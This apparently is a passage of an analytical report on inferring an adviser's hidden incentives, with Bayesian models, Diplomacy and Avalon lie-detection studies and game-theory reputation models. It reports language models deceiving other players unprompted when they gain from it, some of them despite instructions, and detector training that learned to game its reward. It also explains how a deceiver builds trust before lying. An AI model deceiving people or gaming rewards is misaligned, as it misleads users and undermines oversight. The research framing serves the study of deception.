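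A large enough bonus can still outweigh the adviser's benevolence. When B is better, the adviser is indifferent between the two laptops if the bonus is λ/(1 − λ) times what the buyer stands to lose. That bonus is equal to the buyer's loss when λ = 0.5 and nine times the loss when λ = 0.9. A good friend who wouldn't steer you to the worse laptop for a small reward might do so for a large one, particularly if that laptop is only slightly worse for you.

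### Why a bonus weakens a recommendation

The drop from 0.88 to 0.66 is an example of *explaining away*, a pattern of reasoning in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others (Wellman and Henrion, 1993, *Explaining 'explaining away'*). *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an island where several types of mosquito carry the same fever. If you have the fever, you have reason to suspect each type. If a test then shows that an infected mosquito of one type bit you, that accounts for the fever, and you have less reason to suspect the others.

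The recommendation of A corresponds to the fever, and its two possible causes are A's quality and the bonus. The bonus alone is no evidence about A, so a buyer who hears of it before the adviser speaks should still give A a 50% chance. Once the adviser recommends A, the bonus becomes an alternative explanation to A's quality. At λ = 0.9, the bonus has so little influence on the adviser that the recommendation is nearly as strong evidence for A as it would be without the bonus.

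In the two-laptop case, explaining away can bring the buyer back towards its prior but never below it, because the adviser is always at least slightly more likely to name A when A is better. But when Oktar and colleagues asked 77 participants about a credit card that various people recommended, recommendations from a stranger could push participants' ratings below neutral. The researchers suggest that participants considered the possibility that the card was bad for them, which the simulations had left out. For example, a participant might suspect that companies pay the largest bonuses on cards that nobody would otherwise want. The bonus would then be evidence against the card even before anyone recommended it.

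### Advice against the sender's interest

In the last row of the table, the adviser gives up its bonus by recommending B, which makes its advice more credible than if no bonus were offered (0.97 against 0.88). If A had been better, the adviser would have had two reasons to say "A", the bonus and the buyer's welfare, so it would have said "B" only about 2% of the time.

The effect is much weaker for a selfish adviser. At λ = 0.1, a recommendation against the bonus is right with probability 0.69. Such an adviser recommends A almost every time, whichever laptop is better, so many of its rare recommendations of B are mistakes. Advice against the sender's interest is strong evidence only if the sender cares enough about the receiver to have a reason for giving it.

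The buyer also has to know all of the sender's interests, because an adviser who gives up a visible bonus on A may be collecting a larger, hidden bonus on B.

### How people weigh an adviser's bonus

A longer preprint on the model, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, tests it in two online studies with preregistered hypotheses and analyses. In the first study, 626 participants each considered one of three decisions: signing up for a credit card, buying a house or taking a prescribed medicine. Each decision came in 16 versions, combining four advisers with four incentives. For the credit card decision, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and the referral bonus was nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than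 other cards. They then rated how much each adviser cared about them and how good each bonus would be to receive, and the researchers used those ratings as the model's λ and R_S.

Participants believed benevolent advisers more and advisers with larger bonuses less, and the bonus mattered less when the adviser was benevolent. Across the 16 versions, the model's average predictions correlated with the average human ratings at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for medicine. The model fit individual participants less closely. Its predictions correlated positively with the answers of 85% of them, with a mean correlation of 0.60.

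These results don't yet show that people reason as the model does, because a much simpler rule fits them about as well. The researchers subtracted the adviser's incentive from its benevolence (λ − R_S), a slightly refined version of "distrust anyone who earns a bonus". This rule explained 31.9% of the variance in participants' answers, and the model explained 31.7%. The rule also did better on a measure of fit that penalises complexity, since it has no adjustable parameters and the model has three. It did worse at predicting how much each increase in the bonus would lower the ratings. For a given bonus, the rule subtracts the same amount for every adviser, whereas people reacted less to the bonus when the adviser was close to them.

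The rule and the model agree closely when the adviser recommends the option that pays it and the payment is unrelated to the receiver's gain, as in every version in the first study. Otherwise they can differ considerably. Suppose the laptop adviser earns the same bonus on A and B. The bonus then gives it no reason to prefer either, though it still has a reason to say that the buyer needs a laptop. In the model, its advice on which to buy is as good as unpaid advice, at 0.88, but the simple rule would discount it anyway. The rule would also discount an adviser who recommends B despite a bonus on A, although that advice deserves extra weight. Neither study with human participants included these two cases.

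### When a bonus is good news

In the second study, the adviser's gain rose with the receiver's, a third situation in which the rule and the model make different predictions. The 555 participants learned that the adviser and receiver would split the credit card bonus equally, that houses with high commissions were good ones selling urgently at steep discounts, or that drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger incentives now raised participants' ratings. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 in all three domains. The simple rule's predictions were in the wrong direction, with correlations of −0.59, −0.21 and −0.49.

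To handle such cases, the model includes a number ρ that links the two sides' rewards. For positive values of ρ, the receiver's prior that an option is good becomes

P(R_L = 1 | R_S = x) = (1 − ρ)·0.5 + ρ·x

where x is the sender's reward, from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0 the bonus reveals nothing about the option, and with ρ = 1 a full bonus guarantees that the option is good.

If λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 in this formula, a bonus of 1 raises the prior for laptop A to 0.75 and the absence of a bonus lowers it to 0.25. After a recommendation, the buyer's confidence in A is 0.85 with the bonus and 0.71 without. The two effects cancel when ρ is about 0.32. Below that, explaining away is the stronger effect, so the bonus lowers confidence. Cruz and colleagues describe the same reversal with mosquitoes. If two types rarely bite but nearly always bite together, learning that one type bit you makes a bite from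 the other more likely.

The calculation also shows that the bonus improves the buyer's opinion of laptop A before anyone recommends it. The recommendation itself is still weaker evidence when there is a bonus, because the adviser is more likely to name A when A is worse. The participants' ratings can't separate these effects. Someone who stands to receive half of a $1,000 bonus has a $500 reason to call the card a better choice, whatever they think of the adviser's honesty. In the house version, participants rated whether the house was a good deal after reading that high-commission houses sold at a discount. And a doctor's payments for past success are evidence of competence as much as of shared interest.

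The study shows that people don't automatically discount advice because someone earns money from it. But the researchers explained to participants how the payoffs were linked, asked them about it, corrected them, and excluded 83 who still didn't understand. Receivers who have to notice such a link for themselves may do worse.

An opposite rule, which adds the incentive instead of subtracting it, would also fit the second study. No single rule of this kind fits both studies, but people could be switching between two simple rules depending on the situation. The researchers reply that such switching would work only to the extent that it approximated their model. That is a fair defence of the model as a standard for good judgement, but it doesn't establish what people actually compute.

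### How much the evidence supports

A high correlation shows that two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It would be just as high if people discounted paid advice by only half as much as they should under the model. The researchers also fitted three parameters to participants' answers that can change how steeply the model discounts: the sender's consistency β, a similar setting for the naive listener, and an exponent that rescales the benevolence ratings. So people seem to respond to the right factors in the right direction, but the studies don't establish that they discount by the right amount. Cruz and colleagues note that people generally explain away less than they should, which would leave them too trusting of paid advice.

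The vignettes also made the task easier than usual, because they stated the bonus outright and participants judged all 16 versions in a row, so they could hardly miss what was changing. Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, used a game in which two players answered the same questions in turn. Competition encouraged dishonest advice from the first player and made the second player less willing to follow it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted the game in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* and used the Oktar model as a benchmark for language models. They report that people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards an answer they had secretly seen, which is a small difference between deliberate advice and information nobody meant to share. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026),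 in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, had learners guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues given with various intentions, and report limitations in how people reason about random and deliberately misleading clues.

The model has no separate term for competence. Every adviser in the credit card vignette claims to have done a lot of research, but a romantic partner probably knows more than a stranger about which card would suit you. Some of the extra trust that the model attributes to the partner's benevolence may therefore be trust in the partner's knowledge.

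A buyer who gets λ wrong in either direction will misjudge the advice. With the bonus on A, a buyer who mistakes an adviser with λ = 0.9 for one with λ = 0.1 thinks its recommendation has a 51% chance of being right, when the correct figure is 96%. The opposite mistake makes nearly worthless advice look almost certain. In the model by Fang and colleagues, credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are easy to mislead, while vigilant listeners can work out the truth even from a speaker who aims only to persuade, though more slowly.

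The assumption most likely to fail against a determined deceiver is that the sender expects a naive listener. It does no harm in the two-laptop case, because the buyer still does best to choose A even at 66% confidence, so the adviser is right to expect the buyer to follow its advice. But if earlier evidence had left the buyer with only a 30% prior for A, the buyer would choose B whatever the adviser said. With λ = 0.5 and the bonus, the buyer's confidence in A would be 46% after hearing "A", and its confidence in B would be 98% after hearing "B". An adviser who foresaw this would have no reason to pick its messages as the model assumes, so the buyer's likelihoods would be wrong.

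Goodman and Frank review mixed evidence on whether people reason beyond this single round. In one set of experiments, about 15% of participants showed signs of doing so, and a sender who persuades for a living has more reason than most to do the same. Robinson and colleagues cite later work by Ke Fang and others, which found that listeners do not guard against this further step in a speaker's reasoning and that speakers can exploit this.

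## Inferring a sender's hidden interests from offers and behaviour

A buyer who knows how benevolent an adviser is can calculate how much to trust its advice. If the adviser is a stranger, the buyer has to infer its benevolence from its recommendations, offers and behaviour.

### What a recommendation reveals about the adviser

In the two-laptop model, the adviser earns a bonus if the buyer chooses laptop A. Suppose the buyer thinks the adviser is equally likely to be selfish (λ = 0.1) or benevolent (λ = 0.9). Averaged over the cases where A is better and where B is, a selfish adviser recommends A about 97% of the time and a benevolent one about 51% of the time. If the adviser recommends A, the buyer therefore raises the probability that it is selfish from 0.50 to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.51), or 0.66. If it recommends B, which would lose the adviser its bonus if followed, the buyer raises the probability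 that it is benevolent from 0.50 to 0.94.

| What the buyer learns | Chance of this message from a selfish adviser | Chance from a benevolent adviser | Probability that the adviser is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| It said "A"; quality unknown | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| It said "B"; quality unknown | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| It said "A", and A was better | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| It said "A", and B was better | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
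| It said "B", and B was better | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

If the buyer finds out that the paid advice was good, the probability returns to its starting value of 0.50, because both kinds of adviser would have recommended A. Twenty good recommendations that each earned a bonus would also leave it at 0.50. An adviser can build an excellent record this way without revealing anything about its motives, which helps a deceiver who wants to gain trust first. The buyer learns much more when the bonus is on the worse laptop.

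The buyer can also learn from a pattern of recommendations without checking any laptops. Suppose the adviser compares five separate pairs and recommends the laptop with the bonus every time. Each recommendation multiplies the odds that the adviser is selfish by about 1.9, so after five the probability is 96%. This assumes the seller places bonuses without regard to quality. If the better laptop usually carries the bonus, a benevolent adviser would make much the same recommendations.

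The buyer's inferences about the adviser affect how much it should trust the next message. After one paid recommendation, the buyer is 66% confident that A is the better laptop. After a second paid recommendation, on a new pair, it should be only 60% confident that the recommended laptop is better, because it now has more reason to think the adviser is selfish.

### Comparing messages with actions

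A receiver that can observe a sender's actions can compare them with the sender's messages. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) presents an early version of this idea for software agents. In its simulation, a team of agents tries to cover as much of a grid as possible while sharing what they observe. One agent pursues only its own coverage and has learned in training to send messages that mislead the others.

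Each cooperative agent begins by trusting everyone. After every move, it takes the observation that another agent reported and asks what it would have done in that position itself. It then uses its *value function*, a learned estimate of the future reward a party can expect from a situation or action, to compare its own choice with the other agent's actual move:

difference = value of the move I would have made − value of the move it made

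If the difference exceeds a threshold, the agent counts the move as inconsistent with the message and lowers its trust in the sender. The agent can make this comparison without a record of which messages were true.

This check protected the team about as well as a filter trained to reject unusual messages. The filter became ineffective when the cooperative agents retrained and their messages changed, but the check still worked. It wrongly distrusted cooperative agents more often than it wrongly trusted the selfish one, though.

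The check also works only if the agents share a policy or have access to one another's. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent would act differently in the same position even if both were honest, so the check would tend to flag a difference in goals as a lie. To judge a sender with goals of its own, the receiver has to estimate what the sender would gain.

### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tried to do this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. The players negotiate privately in pairs, then all reveal their moves at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. The researchers' method, CTRL-D, relies on CICERO, an agent from Meta that plays Diplomacy at a human level. CICERO's value function estimates how good a set of moves would be for each player.

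Suppose Austria writes to Italy, "Support my army into Serbia and I'll leave Venice alone." CTRL-D first converts the message into a formal proposal that lists the action Austria requests and the action it promises. It then calculates three numbers:

Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Here i is the receiver, Italy, and j is the sender, Austria. In the proposal, Austria asks Italy to do â_i and promises to do â_j. Italy's own plan is a_i, and a_j is what Austria might do instead of keeping its promise. The function u gives the value of a pair of actions to one player in the current position.

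Bait is how much Italy would gain by accepting if Austria kept its word. Switch is how much Italy would lose if it accepted and Austria broke its word. Edge is how much an Austria that intends to break its word would gain from Italy's acceptance. With some invented values, the calculation looks like this:

| Italy's action | Austria's action | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
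| Supports Austria | Keeps its promise | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Follows its own plan | Keeps its promise | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Supports Austria | Attacks Venice | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Follows its own plan | Attacks Venice | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Bait is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08, so the offer is attractive. Switch is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, so trusting it is risky. Edge is 0.28 − 0.15 = 0.13, so Austria would profit if Italy trusted the offer and Austria broke it.

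None of the formulas includes how much Austria values keeping its promise. In the table, Austria does better by attacking than by cooperating (0.28 against 0.20). If cooperating were worth 0.35 to Austria, Austria would have no reason to attack, but Bait, Switch and Edge would stay the same. The three numbers therefore measure Austria's opportunity to profit from a betrayal more than its incentive to commit one, unless the attack that CTRL-D considers is already a good prediction of Austria's next move.

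CTRL-D's only false alarm in the main test was of this kind. Germany told Russia about an Austrian request, suggested a move and promised not to interfere. Germany kept its promise, although betraying Russia might have brought it a short-term gain.

### How well the offers gave lies away

CTRL-D passes the three numbers and a numerical representation of the message's wording to a small neural network, which learns to predict whether the message is a lie. The training and test messages came from twelve games in which people marked each message they sent as truthful or not. These labels are unusually good ground truth because they record what the sender meant to do.

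The test set had 1,000 messages, 80 of them lies. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that were lies, *recall* is the share of lies the method flagged, and *F1* combines the two into one score between 0 and 1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 | 0.380 |
| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 | 0.457 |
| Earlier text classifier | 0.263 | 0.171 | 0.207 |
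| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing promised with predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.090 |

These rates mean that CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. The Llama model, a small language model, was given the board, the message and the moves CICERO expected from the sender. When prompted directly for a judgement, it flagged 45.5% of all messages. Its precision was 0.095, barely better than the 0.08 expected from flagging messages at random. It tended to treat any difference between a proposal and CICERO's predicted moves as a contradiction, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves.

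Wongkamjan and colleagues say they aim to maximise recall, so that a warning can make a player stop and think before accepting a suspicious offer. But CTRL-D misses three lies in four, although a player can take the warnings it does give seriously. The 980 messages it didn't flag still contained 61 lies, so the absence of a warning lowers the chance of a lie only from 8% to about 6%.

Of the 61 missed lies, 41 contained no proposal that CTRL-D could express as moves. Lies in Diplomacy also include false excuses, feigned loyalty and withheld information. A method that works out the sender's gain from a specific action has little to evaluate in a message like "I've always thought of you as my closest ally".

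The results don't show how much of CTRL-D's advantage comes from reasoning about interests. The main comparison doesn't include the same neural network without Bait, Switch and Edge, so the network's training on the wording of lies may account for part of the advantage. The 95% precision is also based on only 20 flagged messages, so the true precision could plausibly be as low as about 75%.

In a second test, on games between people and CICERO, precision fell to 0.727. These games had no lie labels, so human reviewers compared the promises in flagged messages with the senders' final moves. The language model that compared promised moves with predicted moves had a precision of 0.282 on the same data.

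### Inferring which side a player is on

Players of Diplomacy know roughly what the others want, since everyone wants territory, but players of the game Avalon have to work out who wants what. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 250 simplified Avalon games to train language models for this kind of inference.

Each game has three Good players and two Evil ones. The Evil players know everyone's role, while the Good players know only their own. In each round, a leader chooses a team of two or three for a quest, and each member secretly plays a pass or fail card. A single fail card sabotages the quest. Good players always pass, while Evil players may fail the quest or pass it to hide their role. Like good advice that also earns a bonus, a pass by an Evil player doesn't reveal the player's interests, because a Good player would have done the same. The players discuss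 what happened after each quest, and the first side to win three quests wins the game.

One Good player acts as the Investigator, who writes down its reasoning after each discussion. It explains every other player's behaviour twice, once assuming the player is Good and once assuming the player is Evil, and then chooses between the two explanations. This is a verbal form of asking how likely the behaviour would be under each assumption. The Investigator also rates its suspicion on a five-step scale from minimal to extreme.

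The Investigator then records what it thinks each player believes. For strong suspects, it also records what it thinks they expect others to think. In one game, a two-person quest fails and one of its members answers an accusation evasively. The Investigator concludes that this player is probably Evil and is counting on the ambiguity to delay an accusation.

The collection contains 5,000 utterances, including 1,000 by the Investigator. The other 4,000 are labelled with 37 tactics. Some tactics are outright lies, while others mislead with accurate details ("truthful misdirection") or disregard the truth ("bullshitting"). Good players have their own tactics, including honest mistakes, so a false statement doesn't prove which side a player is on.

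By the end of the game, the Investigator's reasoning identifies exactly the two Evil players in 233 of the 250 games. Choosing two of the four other players at random would succeed in one game in six. But this figure overstates what the reasoning could achieve unaided. Language models wrote two versions of each piece of reasoning, and a judge model chose between them. When both versions met all the quality criteria, which happened in 79% of cases, the judge picked the one closer to the true roles. (Two people who reviewed a sample without seeing the roles nearly always made the same choice as the judge.)

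### Trained detectors against frontier models

Saad and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. A model solves a game if its final answer names both Evil players and nobody else.

| Method | Games solved, of 25 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained detector | 18 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.68 |
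| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B before training, same prompt | 12 | 0.72 |
| Naming all four other players | 0 | 0.67 |

F1 can mislead here, because accusing everybody (the last row) earns a higher F1 than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers, which solved 12 games. The number of games solved is a better guide, although the best detector and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by only two games. The best detector was also the best of eight training runs, and the researchers trained that configuration only once. They trained a similar configuration without tactic labels three times, and it solved 15 to 17 games.

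Results depended heavily on what the training rewarded. The researchers first gave much of the reward for well-formed reasoning, such as including both explanations for every player. The models learned to earn this reward without getting better at identifying the Evil players, and some came to accuse about three of the four candidates in every round. Results improved when the reward depended on how well the model's choices and suspicion levels matched the true roles. That training required games with known roles, and real markets rarely have such a record.

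The trained detectors did less well on 20 games played by people. These games have six players, some with special roles, so the Investigator has five suspects. Across all rounds, the trained detectors averaged an F1 of 0.53 to 0.60, depending on how they were trained, while the untrained model scored 0.46 or 0.43, depending on the prompt. Accusing all five suspects every time would score 0.57. However, a larger share of the trained detectors' accusations were correct than under that strategy, since 45% to 58% of the players they named were Evil, compared with 40% of all suspects.

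Training didn't reliably improve the final verdicts. The detector that had solved 18 of the 25 generated games solved 7 of the 20 human ones. The untrained model solved 4 with the same prompt and 8 with the other. The paper gives no scores for the frontier models on the human games, so we don't know whether the small detector still performs about as well as they do.

One likely reason for the drop is that language models wrote the training dialogue. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that this dialogue may lack the hesitations, changes of topic and emotional cues of human deception. The players' behaviour was also artificial, because the researchers fixed the quest results in advance and selected the teams with a numerical rule. A detector trained on such games may partly learn how the models write an Evil player. The researchers haven't tested their detectors on deception outside Avalon.

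### Whether payoffs predict when models deceive

All these inferences assume that a sender is more likely to deceive when it stands to gain. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested whether this holds for language models that nobody has asked to deceive. They had 18 models play simple games for points. In the main version, the model chose A or B, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. The researchers ran 144 trials per condition and counted how often the message misstated the model's choice.

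In the competitive game, one player wins what the other loses, so a player can gain by misleading the other. In one comparison game, every outcome is worth zero points. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often in the competitive game than in the zero-point game, and the effect held in four models after correction for multiple tests. Eleven models misstated their choice more often when the other player had yet to choose than when the other player had already chosen and the message could not affect the outcome.

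A cooperative game gave less clear results. Both players did best if they both chose A, but B was the safe option. The paper's results section lists four models that misstated their choice less often here than in the competitive game, but its discussion mentions only one such model. When models misstated their choice in the cooperative game, they mostly announced A after choosing B (244 trials, against 66 in which they announced B after choosing A). This fits Aumann's worry that a hunter who had already decided to hunt rabbits would still promise to hunt stag.

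Payoffs therefore help to predict deception, but models with identical payoffs behaved very differently. The highest rate of misstatement in the competitive game was about 50%. At that rate, a message about two options has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the receiver learns nothing from it. A model that misstates its choice 10% of the time has a ratio of 9, so its messages are useful evidence. A receiver that knew only the payoffs couldn't tell these models apart.

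Eight models deceived significantly less when the prompt included a reminder that lying is morally wrong. GPT-4 Turbo stopped deceiving entirely, but Llama 3 70B still deceived at a relatively high rate. A receiver that saw the sender's instructions therefore couldn't assume that the sender would follow them.

Models that scored better on separate reasoning tests tended to adjust more to the payoffs. Causal reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the increase in misstatements from the zero-point game to the competitive one. If this holds generally, a receiver could learn more from the incentives of a capable sender than from those of a weak one, whose false messages would more often be noise. The study can't establish this for current systems, because it tested much older models, including the Claude 3 family and GPT-4 Turbo.

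### Rare lies and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. In the twelve Diplomacy games that Wongkamjan and colleagues used, players marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. A detector that caught 80% of these lies and wrongly flagged 10% of the truthful messages would catch 674 lies and raise 1,645 false alarms, so only 29% of its warnings would be correct.

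Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use the general formula:

precision = (hit rate × π) / (hit rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

Here π is the *base rate*, the share of all messages that are deceptive. This is Bayes' rule again, with the detector's warning as the message and π as the prior.

The researchers prompted language models to pursue ten kinds of hidden aim, such as promoting a product without saying so, and asked other models to act as judges and detect these aims. Half the test responses contained a hidden aim. The table applies the formula to two of the judges, to CTRL-D and to the invented detector. Each entry is the share of warnings that would be correct.

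| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | If half are deceptive | If 5% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 89% | 30% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 10% | 88% | 28% | 7% |
| o3 | 48% | 3% | 94% | 46% | 14% |
| CTRL-D | 24% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 92% | 69% |

GPT-5.4 seems reliable on a balanced test, but if only 5% of messages were deceptive, nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. CTRL-D would stay precise because it wrongly flagged only one of 920 truthful messages, though a single error is too few to estimate its false-alarm rate well. Detection may be harder outside the laboratory, since Srivastav and colleagues made the hidden aims obvious and limited each exchange to one response.

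The judges in the table didn't know which kind of aim to look for. GPT-5.4's average F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.84 when the researchers described the specific aim to it, but only to 0.78 when they gave it all ten descriptions at once. A receiver therefore benefits from a definite idea of what the sender might want, such as a commission on laptop A.

A receiver can also use senders' interests to pick out messages with a higher base rate of lies. Suppose 5% of all messages are lies, but the rate is 20% among messages whose sender would profit from being believed. If the receiver uses the hypothetical detector only on the second group, 67% of its warnings will be correct instead of 30%. However, the receiver will miss any lie whose motive it fails to recognise.

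The precision a detector needs depends on what the receiver does with a warning. If the buyer only asks the seller for another photograph, warnings that are right 29% of the time may be enough. The same detector would be a poor basis for banning sellers, because about seven in ten of those it flagged would have told the truth.

### Mistakes, motives and the limits of behaviour

A broken promise doesn't prove that the sender lied. The reviewers of CICERO's games compared promises with final moves, but a Diplomacy player may promise something sincerely and then change plans after hearing from someone else.

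Changing the incentives can sometimes distinguish a careless adviser from a selfish one. Without a bonus, the selfish adviser in the two-laptop model names the better laptop 60% of the time. So does a benevolent but careless adviser whose consistency β is 0.44 instead of 4, so you can't tell them apart from their unpaid advice. When A carries a bonus but B is the better laptop, the selfish adviser recommends A 96% of the time and the careless one 41%.

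The bonus separates the two advisers only because the model assumes that both choose messages in the same basic way, favouring those that serve their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's goals without some assumption about rationality.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a *planner* p, which turns those goals into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it. For any behaviour and any set of goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals, because a planner can ignore the goals and always produce that behaviour.

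An adviser that always recommends laptop A may want the bonus and pursue it competently. It may instead want to help the buyer but hold a fixed, mistaken belief that A is better. Or it may have no goals and be repeating a script, which is quite possible for a software agent. Further recommendations of A can't rule out any of these explanations. The problem remains even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

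They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goals. An explanation such as "it has no goals and just does this" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, so it is among the simplest. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases needs a longer program.

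Reversing both the goals and the planner also gives an explanation of about the same length. Under the softmax rule, the probabilities depend on β times the reward R, and (−β) × (−R) equals β × R. An adviser that wants to help and usually picks the most helpful message therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to do harm and usually picks the least harmful message.

People dismiss the incompetent villain because of what they already assume about how agents pursue their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions. A receiver can therefore still infer a sender's motives despite the theorem, but the conclusion depends partly on assumptions that the receiver can't test by watching the sender.

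If the bonus and the kind of laptop stay the same, the buyer can predict the adviser's next recommendation from earlier ones without knowing the adviser's goals. It needs to know the goals when the situation changes, for instance when the seller doubles the bonus. The selfish adviser would then favour A even more strongly, while the scripted one would carry on as before.

Assumptions that work for people may also fit some AI senders badly. Taylor and Bergen describe one of the models they tested, Gemma 3 1B, as generally noisy. In the cooperative game, it accounted for 27 of the 66 trials in which a model announced the safe option after choosing the cooperative one. A receiver that assumed every false message had a purpose would look for a motive behind these 27 too, although they may have been random errors.

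## Senders who expect to be scrutinised

The selfish adviser in the two-laptop model doesn't try to hide its motives, so its recommendations gradually reveal them. An adviser that knows the buyer is watching can pass up small gains to look benevolent, or mix its lies with enough ordinary mistakes that nobody can tell the lies from the mistakes.

### Building a reputation in order to spend it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender with uncertain motives. In the simplest case, the sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy benefits from a lie only if the receiver believes it, so it has a reason to build a reputation by providing accurate and valuable information for a while. The theory also describes when it benefits the enemy to use that reputation to deceive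 the receiver.

Suppose a lie today would gain the enemy 1 and a lie next period would gain it 5. The receiver stops listening after the first lie it discovers, and the enemy values a gain next period at 0.9 times the same gain today.

Lie now: 1

Tell the truth now and lie next period: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

The enemy gives accurate advice today and waits for the chance to gain 5. It would do this even if it lost 1 today by helping someone it wants to harm, because it would still come out 3.5 ahead. If it loses nothing by telling the truth, it would wait up to 15 periods for that chance.

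If every lie were worth 1, though, waiting one period would be worth only 0.9, and the enemy would lie straight away. But a buyer might try out a new adviser on a few cheap purchases before asking about an expensive one. An enemy who expects the expensive purchase then has a strong reason to give honest advice on the cheap ones. The trial would reveal more if the adviser couldn't tell which purchases mattered most to the buyer.

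If every enemy waited until the big decision to lie, rational receivers would distrust advice about that decision and believe everything before it, so an enemy could do better by lying earlier. In equilibrium, enemies therefore tell their first lie at different times.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested whether people play this way. Each receiver got 20 messages from the same sender about whether a hidden state was 0 or 1, and learned after each decision whether the message had been true. In the main version, the fifth decision counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's decisions were from the truth.

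In the main version, about 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and lied on the fifth message. In equilibrium, between about 8% and 18% of senders would do this, depending on the version of the game, and they would earn no more than senders using the other equilibrium strategies. In the experiment, the tactic earned the most because a majority of receivers were no more cautious on the fifth message.

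Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to coarse reasoning. They had told receivers that human senders lie half the time on average. A receiver who takes this to mean half the time in every round would expect only 5 of every 80 people to get through four rounds without lying. Since 20 of every 100 senders are computers, the receiver is then 80% confident that a sender with a clean record is a computer, and puts the risk of a lie in the fifth message at 10%.

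The researchers organise their results with a model in which three-quarters of the human senders lie at random and the other quarter wait until the fifth message to lie. After four rounds, about 44 of the 100 senders still have a clean record: 20 computers, 20 people waiting to lie and about 4 random liars. A fifth message from one of these senders therefore has a 50% chance of being a lie. The receiver misjudges this risk by applying an average rate of lying to the message on which a lie benefits the sender most.

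Quoting an average rate to receivers may have encouraged this mistake. But receivers who also knew what the senders wanted behaved much the same in their first two games and improved only with further play.

A sender can also build a reputation for ignorance. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who may have a source of secret intelligence. The target knows the spy is an adversary but doesn't know whether the spy has such a source. The spy avoids using what it knows for a while, and the target, believing its secrets are safe, starts to act on them more openly.

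### Honest mistakes as cover

One lie was enough to expose a sender in that experiment because the computers never made mistakes, but honest advisers sometimes do. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders whose own information is unreliable, such as insiders who make announcements about an asset they trade. The public can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie or an error, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

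Suppose an honest adviser is wrong 10% of the time and an opportunistic one 40% of the time, counting both lies and errors. At first, the buyer thinks it is equally likely to have either type.

After a wrong message, multiply the odds of honesty by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25

After an accurate message, multiply them by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5

One wrong message lowers the probability that the adviser is honest from 0.50 to 0.20. Three accurate messages bring it back to 0.46, and a fourth brings it to 0.56, which is higher than before the lie. If the buyer gives every message the same weight, the adviser can lie about one expensive laptop and restore its reputation by telling the truth about four cheap ones.

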